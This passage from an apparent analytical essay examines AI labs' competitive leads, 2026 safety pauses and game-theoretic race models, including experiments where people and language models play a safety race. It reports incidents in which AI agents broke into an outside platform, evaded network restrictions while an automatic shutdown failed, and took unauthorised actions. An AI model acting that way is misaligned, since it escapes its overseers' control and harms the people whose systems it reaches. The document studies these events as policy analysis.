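Sales can still fund internal care. A developer with a popular coding model can spend the profits on tests that no customer asked for. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining a new model to better protect model weights from theft. Anthropic could afford to wait, with about \$132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. But most of its revenue came from recent models, so a developer that funds care this way has to stay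 close enough to the frontier to keep selling its models.

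## How long leads last and what slowing down has cost

Premise 5 of the argument is that a careful developer can neither close the gap with its rivals by imitating them nor offset it with an initial lead. If methods spread quickly, a careful developer that has fallen behind can catch up by copying them, but one that is ahead soon loses its lead.

### How followers catch up

When a laboratory publishes a method, anyone can use it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, counts on this to spread safety methods from Anthropic to its competitors. Capability methods spread the same way, so some experts worried that other laboratories would copy the recurrent depth in OpenAI's Astra.

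Employees also take what they know to their next job. As of mid-August, OpenAI had recently lost its heads of safety systems and ethics and other senior staff, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). And a follower can train its model on a leading model's answers, gaining some of the benefit of the leader's training without the full expense.

A follower that learns nothing directly from the leader can still wait for costs to fall. In ChinaTalk's interview *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, held after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Amodei estimated that the cost of producing a model of a given quality falls roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs the leader \$1 billion would cost a follower about \$630 million four months later and \$250 million after a year. He expected several companies to produce models of the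 same quality cheaply while also spending more on stronger ones.

A toy calculation shows what imitation does to a careful lineage. Let $L_n$ be its calendar lag after generation $n$, in months. Checking costs it $\tau$ months in every generation, and imitation recovers a share $\rho$ of the existing lag:

$$L_{n+1} = (1-\rho)L_n + \tau.$$

Without imitation, a lineage that loses a month per generation is ten months behind after ten generations. If imitation recovers a quarter of the lag each generation (an invented figure), the lineage is 3.8 months behind after ten. Its lag never exceeds four months, which is $\tau/\rho$, the time lost per generation divided by the fraction of the lag recovered. Recovery is proportional to the lag because a developer further behind has more to copy.

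The same process shrinks a careful developer's lead. If nobody imitates the leader, a six-month lead leaves time for a month of checks in each of six generations. If rivals recover a quarter of the remaining lead in each generation, it leaves time for checks in barely three.

Imitation has limits, especially for a careful developer. Training on the answers of a poorly checked model could bring in that model's faults, so a careful developer has to spend time checking what it copies. It also needs enough chips to use what it learns. If it relies entirely on copying, it can stay close to the leader but will never get ahead.

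### Three months, four months or seven

Among followers, the lag is best measured for developers of open-weight models. Since January 2026, their best models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. That is a gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI earlier estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points.

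The lag looks longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives separate estimates for cybersecurity and for a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture. The UK's AI Security Institute also estimated the lag in cybersecurity, as Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

| Skill | How far open-weight models trail | Who estimated it |
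|---|---|---|
| General capability, earlier estimate | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability, since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | UK AI Security Institute |
| Visual reasoning, September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

These figures measure how long ago a closed model reached the level that open models have reached now, not how long an open model will need to reach today's frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes this distinction with an example from June. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

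Epoch's own figures show a similar discrepancy. At the frontier's recent rate of 14 to 16 points a year, gaining 8 points takes six or seven months, not four. Perhaps the closed models improved in jumps, or faster than their long-run rate, during the months Epoch averaged.

The toy calculation predicts that followers that imitate the leader will have a bounded lag. Many open-weight developers are Chinese companies with restricted access to the most advanced chips, yet their lag has stayed at a few months. A careful developer with as many chips as its rivals might therefore expect to do at least as well. The comparison is loose, though, because open-weight developers fall behind for reasons other than care, and a company that skips safety work has more time for copying.

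### How often first place changes hands

Leads between the closed laboratories are shorter still. In September 2026, Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that it would be hard for anyone else to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. On 28 October, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which took first place on the Artificial Analysis index, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*.

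Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives Carbon 59 points, one more than Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released five weeks earlier, and two more than GPT-6 Astra. On 9 November, twelve days after Google's announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Its score of 65 put Anthropic back in first place, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

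Who leads also depends on the ranking. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports the results of Arena, where users compare anonymous answers, for the week of 16 to 22 November. Google held the first three places, Anthropic's best model came fifth, and no OpenAI model was in the top ten. Only 21 Elo points separated first from fifth, so users would prefer the top Google model's answer to Anthropic's about 53% of the time. On the separate ranking for building websites, Anthropic was first.

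All these rankings leave out the unreleased models that laboratories use internally, so a developer's lead in research could be longer or shorter than its lead on a public index.

### Spending a lead on safety

A developer that is ahead could use its lead for safety work, slowing or stopping its capabilities work until its nearest rival had almost caught up and using the time to test and repair its models. Amodei also sees the lead as worth having because a leading company can do more to pull others towards better practices. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the whole field.

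thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company can set an example from second or joint first place, and that racing for the lead encourages others to race too. This reduces what a lead is worth. If a developer builds up a three-month lead but speeds up everyone else by a month in doing so, it has gained only two months for safety.

How long a lead lasts depends on how much the developer slows down. A developer three months ahead can stop for three months before its rival catches up. If it instead works at 80% of the rival's speed, it loses a fifth of a month of lead every month, so the lead lasts 15 months. Both figures assume that the rival doesn't speed up by imitating the developer.

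In his first essay on pacing, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei hopes for "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. But he also says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A three-month lead would provide only a quarter of the shorter period he hopes for. Even if all the American developers slowed down together, they could gain a year only if their lead over China were the full twelve months. thezvi thinks that lead is larger than Amodei says, especially if China would have to push the frontier forward by itself.

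The clearest case of a developer giving up part of its lead is Anthropic's decision to hold Claude Mythos back from general release between February and June 2026. Amodei later wrote, in a post quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

Meanwhile, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with additional safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) judged it nearly as good as Mythos at carrying out cyberattacks. So Anthropic's restraint kept Mythos itself from people who might misuse it, but comparable abilities soon became publicly available anyway.

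Anthropic mostly gave up sales. Its staff used Mythos Preview in their research that spring, so the delay didn't stop them from using their best model to develop the next generation. In the terms used earlier, holding back a product is closer to a level cost than a carried one.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI first slowed down in the summer of 2026, after two warnings. In July, agents it was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had taken part. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities.

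The resulting pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that OpenAI stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each kind of work before allowing it again. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it checked its models' behaviour and its safeguards at a smaller scale. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI as saying "we temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

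In its safety overview, OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research. The only figure it gave for the changes was for monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute of the work it covers. With a fixed supply of chips, a developer could therefore do only about 83% as much of the monitored work as before.

Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, says that monitoring internal inference takes substantial compute and notes that OpenAI doesn't monitor all of its own. Monitoring may matter more to a lineage than the pause, because it uses compute in every generation.

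In a second incident, on 20 September, an agent in a search test that was supposed to run offline got around network restrictions and used an outside chatbot. The automatic shutdown failed, and staff stopped the test by hand two and a half hours after an alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. OpenAI ended the affected training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It set no restart date, and work would resume only after staff had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tried again to break the system.

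Later that month, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published what it lost through these decisions, but its release dates give some idea. It launched the mid-tier GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October at half its predecessor's price, so it could still compete on price while its flagship was delayed. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). If that model was released in place of GPT-6.1 Astra, customers got their new flagship between two and a half and seven weeks late, depending on when in October OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

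The new model made little immediate difference to OpenAI's standing with users. It entered Arena's website-building ranking in fifth place, two Elo points above GPT-6 Astra, a gap well within the margin of error. The pauses may have left OpenAI with less to release, but one narrow ranking in a model's first week is weak evidence of that.

The August pause caused no visible loss of revenue either. Thezvi's reading is that OpenAI did better than Anthropic in the third quarter. The September pause came too late in that quarter to affect it much.

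### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic said in a post of 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks after Claude took unauthorised actions. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and gave pretraining researchers safeguard and security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work.

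Three weeks after the post, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which went to the top of the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, but customers had complained about the models themselves, and nobody has separated the effect of the missing features from the effect of that dissatisfaction. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but its estimate covers a year, so a few slow weeks would hardly show in it.

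On 30 November Amodei announced the next delay, which did not follow an incident. Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks that could grow if its safety work was not far enough along. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that "a six-week delay is very substantial."

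Anthropic is using a six-week delay in training its next AI model to make its model weights harder to steal and to review its training data for alignment problems. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that it is moving well over 100 people to such work and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic has also put off the general release of some frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

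The loss may be less than six weeks of progress. Smaller-scale research continues, and its results could improve the training run when it starts. The chips Anthropic reserved for the run can do other work in the meantime.

Tech Trenches questions whether the delay means much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one, and the company kept releasing products on schedule. Anthropic had also already told investors about the delay in its prospectus of 26 October, which described a postponement of more than a month as a business risk. Because a false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something.

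In August, Heath had expected a strong market reaction if a listed company did what OpenAI was doing. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day because MSCI was adding them to its global indexes, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay.

Anthropic is also trying out a shorter, recurring wait. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for capabilities research, though it can use it for safety and security work as soon as the model is approved for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait.

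Withholding a new model from researchers for 14 days delays their work less than a 14-day pause would, because they can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 10% faster, they lose about a day and a quarter of work at the new pace. If it would double the speed of research, they lose a week. The loss therefore grows as the speedup from each new model grows.

### What six weeks are worth

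The frontier gains 14 to 16 points a year on Epoch's index, so a six-week delay corresponds to about 1.6 to 1.8 points. If task horizons double every four months, six weeks of full-speed work could lengthen the tasks a model can handle by 27%. If the frontier is now moving at 1.9 times its earlier pace, the rate METR found at Anthropic, the same delay would be 3 to 3.5 points on the index.

These amounts are small compared with the 8-point gap between closed and open-weight models. But a six-week delay is over a third of a four-month lead, and three such delays in a row would use up all of it.

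Delays look more harmful on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic's best public score rose from 58 to 65 in the seven weeks between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. At that pace, a six-week delay would put a developer 6 points behind, which is the margin by which Fable 5.2 passed Google's Carbon. Two releases are too few to establish a trend, and Anthropic may have developed the two models largely in parallel. Still, a six-week delay could plausibly move a developer from first place to second, though it looks far too small to put one out of business.

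The delay will take some time to affect Anthropic's position, because a developer can release a model only after pretraining, reinforcement learning and testing. Even if rivals keep going at full speed, the models Anthropic sells in early 2027 may be unaffected.

### Who really paid for the pauses

A two-week pause corresponds to only about half a point on Epoch's index, too little to notice among models that differ for many other reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed down in the same weeks of August, so each lost less ground than it would have by pausing alone. Their relative positions afterwards therefore do not show how far a company would fall behind if only it paused. Google took first place in October, which might be because the other two had slowed down, but it also had a strong new model and was itself releasing it slowly, to cyber defenders first.

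OpenAI spent those weeks in August and September securing environments that a more careful developer might have secured beforehand, so at least part of the delay came from taking too little care. If a rival saved a week in every generation by skipping a security check, but lost two weeks to an incident in every second generation, it would save no time on average.

It is also unclear how much the pauses improved safety. Fortune (2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who called the changes of pace a good first step but said serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, emphasized having "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes. By her test, a six-week delay could be too long or far too short.

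A developer loses time to an incident only if it stops afterwards. OpenAI chose to stop, and Axios expected market pressure to help decide how long such efforts would last. A rival that carried on after an incident would save the time needed for both the check and the pause.

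## Race models: why competitors cut safety

Premise 6 of the argument is that rivals will skip safety precautions, and that no agreement or law will stop them. A developer that is free to choose may want its models to be safe and still cut a test short because it expects its competitors to cut theirs. Game theorists analyse such situations by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice.

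### A race with one winner

Much of the later work builds on a short model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. In this model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI under the following rules:

- Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
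- The team with the highest score, $c - s$, wins by building its AI first.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$.

The enmity between teams is $e$. At 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. How much capability matters is set by $\mu$. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, which is a tenth of the range of capabilities if $\mu$ is 10. If $\mu$ is 0.5, the least capable team can beat the most capable one by taking no precautions.

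Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all of them choose the same $s$. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of a rival is worth $s - s(1-e) = se$ to it. But it was already going to win one race in $n$, and in those races a disaster is now more likely by $\varepsilon$. It gains from the cut if $se/\mu$ is greater than $1/n$, so the teams stop cutting at

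$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

If $\mu$ is at least $en$, the teams never start cutting safety. Teams that do cut safety stop because winning is worth less as safety falls. When every team is likely to cause a disaster, it matters less which of them wins.

### Two teams, with and without information

Suppose two teams with $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$ have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1. If neither team knows either capability, the formula gives $s = 1$, so both take every precaution and the more capable team wins with no risk of disaster.

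Now suppose each team knows its own capability $x$ but not its rival's. In equilibrium, a team that chooses safety $s$ wins with probability $x - s$, so its expected payoff is $s(x - s)$, which is highest at $s = x/2$. The more capable team chooses 0.75 and still wins, but with a 25% chance of disaster.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader knows it is only 0.4 ahead. Its rival can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below $s - 0.4$, which is better for the rival than losing as long as $s$ is above 0.4. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. In general, a leader that is ahead by $\Delta$ can choose a safety level of $\Delta/e$, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken.

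The same team wins in all three cases, so the teams gain nothing from the precautions they drop.

For other capabilities the numbers differ. With a lead of more than one point, full information would allow the leader to be completely safe. The table averages over all the capabilities that the teams could have, with $\mu = 2$ throughout:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
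|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, $e = 1$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, $e = 1$ | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, $e = 0.5$ | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, $e = 0.5$ | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams increase the risk in every column, and lower enmity reduces it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same notion of enmity to study a promise by developers to share very large profits, which would make losing to a rival less bad.

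In some cases, however, adding teams reduces the risk. When teams know only their own capability, only the weaker ones take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With $\mu = 4$ and $e = 0.5$, the chance of disaster is therefore 4.0% with five teams, compared with 4.7% with two.

The effect of information is the most surprising result and the least robust. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a later model in which publishing capabilities reduces risk unless rivalry is fierce and a team that cuts corners is almost certain to win. Gan describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. Developers could hardly return to complete ignorance of their rivals' capabilities anyway, since they publish benchmark scores with every release.

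### A team that never cuts corners

All the teams in this model cut safety whenever it pays. A careful developer does not, so suppose that one of the two teams always chooses $s = 1$ and that its rival knows this. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider this case, but their rules are enough to work it out. With $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$, the results are:

| | Careful team's chance of winning | Chance of disaster | Chance of disaster if both teams cut corners |
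|---|---|---|---|
| Each team knows its own capability | 44% | 4% | 33% |
| Both teams know both capabilities | 12.5% | 17% | 42% |

The careful team gives up little when capabilities are secret, because its rival no longer has to match another team's safety cuts and so takes more precautions too. If capabilities are public, the rival can see exactly how much safety it must drop to win, and the careful team wins only if it is at least one point ahead.

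Today's frontier developers are probably closer to the second row, since they follow each other's scores and are rarely more than a few months apart, although each keeps some models private. If so, the race model supports the claim that a lone careful developer usually loses the race. But it also predicts that one developer's care makes the whole race much safer, even when that developer loses.

### When helping a laggard lowers safety

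Armstrong and colleagues hand out capability at random, but real developers have to buy it. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. If $X_p$ and $X_s$ are the amounts it spends on each, then

$$p = B X_p^{\beta} \quad \text{and} \quad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}.$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are productivity factors, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly returns to more computing power diminish. The key parameter, $\theta$, sets how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. A developer avoids causing a disaster with probability $s/(1+s)$. Its chance of winning is its share of total performance, so a developer with twice its rival's performance wins two times out of three.

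Suppose computing power gets cheaper and two identical developers each double their spending on both performance and safety. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, $s$ changes by a factor of $2^{(1-\theta)/2}$. A developer's 80% chance of avoiding disaster then rises to 83% if $\theta$ is 0.5 and falls to 77% if $\theta$ is 1.5. Cheaper computing power therefore makes the race safer only if $\theta$ is below $\alpha/\beta$, which is 1 here.

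Nobody has measured $\theta$ for alignment. Frontier models are getting harder to test, which suggests that $\theta$ is above 0, at least for hidden misalignment, but doesn't show whether it is above 1.

Jensen and colleagues then ask which developer a government should help if it can give cheap computing power to only one of them. When $\theta$ is low, helping the weaker developer can make the race safer, because a developer that is far behind has a strong reason to cut corners and the subsidy weakens that reason. When $\theta$ is high, a closer race makes both developers spend more on performance and less on safety. It is then better to help the stronger one, which can use part of its advantage for precautions, and at very high values it is best to help neither. This agrees with the fully informed version of the earlier model, in which a leader can only be as safe as its lead allows.

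Jensen and colleagues define a safety-conscious developer as one that believes safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, a government does better to subsidise that developer when its rival thinks safety is trivially easy. When the two developers differ only somewhat, the subsidy often lowers overall safety because the rival responds by cutting corners. A small advantage for a slightly more careful laboratory could therefore do harm, while an enormous one would help because competitors would no longer be a threat and the subsidised developer could concentrate on safety.

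That last result assumes that a developer gains nothing from extra performance once it is sure to win, which is doubtful for a company with customers. Jensen and colleagues could not solve the equations exactly, so they computed the equilibrium for many combinations of values. Their findings are patterns in those computed results and have not been proved to hold in general.

### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

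A sensible company might join a race that it expects to end badly. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do a wide range of cognitive work at least as well as people. Firms in the model can expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size, but in a larger market they race even though they expect a loss from achieving it.

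An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the other, while a disaster costs each firm 300. Whoever builds it has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. A firm that wins can expect

$$0.6 \times 100 - 0.4 \times 300 = -60,$$

and a firm that loses can expect $-120$. If both race and each wins half the time, each can expect $-90$. Dropping out while the other continues is worse, at $-120$. Both would be better off if neither built AGI, because then each would get 0.

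*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that waiting does not protect a firm if ruin is equally likely whoever moves first.

In the example, a firm that trusts its own safety work has even more reason to race. If its chance of causing a disaster is only 10%, winning is worth 60 to it, and its expected result from racing rises to $-30$, while dropping out still gives it $-120$. A careful developer can therefore find racing more attractive than a careless one does, because it fears what would happen if its rival won.

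This conclusion assumes that the rival will keep racing regardless of what the firm does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that assumption, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race. It also argues that people may overestimate the benefits of racing. In the example, the less careful firm does better by holding back if doing so gives it more than a 25% chance that its rival will hold back too. The careful firm needs more than a 75% chance.

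Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that fragmentation, which divides the same total resources among more firms, leads firms to shift resources from safety to speed. This increases the chance that AGI causes a disaster when it arrives. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the chance of disaster depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

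### Deploying early or waiting to learn

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can deploy an AI technology straight away or spend a period testing it first. Early deployment shows everyone whether the technology is safe, and a firm can withdraw it if it isn't. A firm that deploys before its rival keeps a larger share of the market afterwards.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the two systems are so similar that they are either both safe (90% likely) or both unsafe, and that testing would reveal which. The market for a safe system is worth 10 in the first period and 100 in the second. A firm that deploys early without its rival keeps 70% of the second-period market, and one that releases an unsafe system has to pay 100 in damages. The table gives the firm's expected profit:

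| | Rival waits | Rival deploys early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 45 | 27 |
| Firm deploys early | 62 | 39.5 |

Each firm earns more by deploying early, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip the test and earn 39.5 each, although they would have earned 45 each if both had waited. Without the first-mover advantage, a firm that deployed alone would earn only 44, so both would wait.

Competition can also make firms too slow. If tests are poor and the systems are very similar, a firm can learn more by watching its rival's customers than by testing. Each may then wait for the other to take the risk, even when both would profit if both went ahead. Choi and colleagues find that as the technology seems more likely to be unsafe, firms first rush, then hold back too much, and finally stay out of the market, as they would if they cooperated. Firms are more likely to rush when the first-mover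 advantage is large or their systems are similar. They may also rush only because each fears missing out if the other rushes.

A careful developer could therefore benefit from coming second in a market where the leader's mistakes are visible. Coming second is much less likely to help with hidden misalignment, because a period of use may not reveal it, and withdrawing a model does not undo the work it has already done on its successor.

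### Repeated choices and the chance of discovery

*To regulate or not* (2020), by the computer scientist The Anh Han of Teesside University and several co-authors, describes a race with many rounds. In each round, every developer chooses Safe or Unsafe. Unsafe development is faster, and whoever has made the most progress at the end wins a large prize.

There is also some income in every round. The developers share a benefit $b$ in proportion to their speed, and those that choose Safe pay a cost $c$. Let $k$ of the $N$ developers choose Safe and let unsafe development be $v$ times as fast. Each safe developer then receives

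$$\frac{b}{k + v(N-k)} - c,$$

and each unsafe developer receives $v$ times the fraction, without paying $c$. With two developers, $b = 4$, $c = 1$ and $v = 1.5$, both receive 1 if they choose Safe and 2 if they choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the unsafe developer receives 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.

Unsafe therefore has the higher payoff in any single round, whatever the other developer does. Han and his co-authors add a chance that others find out about unsafe work, in which case the developer gets nothing that round. Against a safe rival, an unsafe developer with a detection probability of $q$ has an expected payoff of $2.4(1-q)$. This is less than the 1 it would get by being safe if $q$ is above about 58%. The final prize makes unsafe work more attractive, so the detection probability needed to deter it could be higher in a full race. A developer that shortens an internal test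 is very unlikely to be caught nearly that often unless outsiders can see its records.

### People in an experimental race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people behave as these models predict. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a technology company. A Safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5, with the same income per round as in the example above. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company in front won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies shared the prize.

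Unsafe choices also created a risk of a setback, in which a company lost all its earnings from the race. Only companies that won or tied faced this risk. If they had always chosen Unsafe, the probability was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. If they had chosen Unsafe half the time, it was half that.

Under these rules, a player can gain a lot from a little carelessness. Two players who always choose Safe in a nine-round race, the average length, earn 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins by half a step and, even in the 90% group, has only a 10% chance of a setback, so the expected payoff is about 99. Choosing Unsafe in every round would give only about 12. The opponent can see the move and respond, and then both carry some risk.

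Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. But participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and a separate test of their willingness to gamble did not predict how they played. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

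The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that people copied their opponents. The odds that someone chose Unsafe were more than twice as high if their opponent had just done so. Falling behind seemed to matter too, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out each player's first move.

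Because these patterns come from exploratory analysis, another experiment needs to confirm them. The study also can't show that competition causes unsafe choices, since every participant had a rival. A setback in the study hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

Even so, the participants didn't behave like competitors who calculate the best reply. In one version of the researchers' own model, where successful strategies spread quickly, players choose Unsafe about 99%, 98% and 2% of the time as the maximum risk rises. Real participants behaved almost the same at a maximum risk of 60% as at 90%. The model came closer to the data only when the researchers made its players much more erratic.

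If developers copy their rivals' last move, restraint could spread as well as carelessness. OpenAI did not match Anthropic's restraint over Mythos in spring 2026. Both companies slowed down that August, but each for its own reasons. Two episodes are too few to establish how the companies respond to each other.

### Language models in the same race

In an AI lineage, models may eventually make some of these choices themselves. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player race and compared their first five rounds with those of the human participants:

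| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The models played very differently from one another, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. The opponent's last move best predicted what Claude Sonnet 5 would do, as it did for people, while how far ahead or behind GPT-5-nano was best predicted its choices. In races with three, four and five players, the two OpenAI models in that test did not become steadily less safe as the number of competitors grew.

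Instructions had a much larger effect. Pham and colleagues told some models to play an executive with a particular attitude to risk. The share of Unsafe choices was 51 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious, depending on the model. In this game, a model's caution depended heavily on its developer's instructions.

Some of the models may not have understood the game. In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with arbitrary letters. They did not run this check on the seven models in the comparison. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how a model would weigh speed against safety in real research, where nobody labels the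 options "Safe" and "Unsafe".

### What the results depend on

The pessimistic predictions rely on assumptions that may not hold for AI lineages. One is that safety always slows a developer down. Suppose some precautions partly make up for the slowdown they cause, so that full safety lowers a team's score by only half a point in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. This has the same effect as doubling $\mu$. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 42% to 23% if capabilities are public, and from 33% to 8% if each team knows only its own. If safety didn't lower scores at all, every team would take full precautions. Reducing the alignment tax therefore also makes rivals less likely to skip precautions, although this helps least with checks for hidden faults, where the tax may be rising.

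Another assumption is a single prize, whereas today's developers share a large market and can survive in second place. If a rival's success is only half as bad as a disaster, the chance of disaster in the model with two teams and public capabilities is again 23%.

Most of these models also leave out spillovers, except for what firms learn by watching each other in Choi and colleagues' model. Leads shrink when capability methods spread. In the earlier example, a leader 0.4 points ahead had a 60% chance of causing a disaster, and if its rival closed a quarter of that lead by copying, the chance would rise to 70%. Safety methods can spread too, which makes care easier for everyone. The overall effect depends on which methods spread faster, and nobody seems to have measured that.

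Finally, the models with a single winner describe one race, while a lineage goes through many generations, so a modest risk in each one adds up. If every generation has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in ten generations is about 40%. But repetition also gives developers a reason for restraint that a single race does not. A rival that notices a skipped test can skip one of its own in the next generation, so the time saved may not last. And if developers tend to copy each other's last move, as the people in the experiment did, a developer that keeps its checks makes its rivals more likely to keep theirs.

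## Models of restraint: when slowing down works

In most of the race models above, competitors choose how careful to be only once. Real developers can watch each other and change speed at any time, so one might slow down in the hope that the others will follow. Several economic models from 2026 examine when that hope is reasonable, and how much a developer achieves if it slows down alone.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

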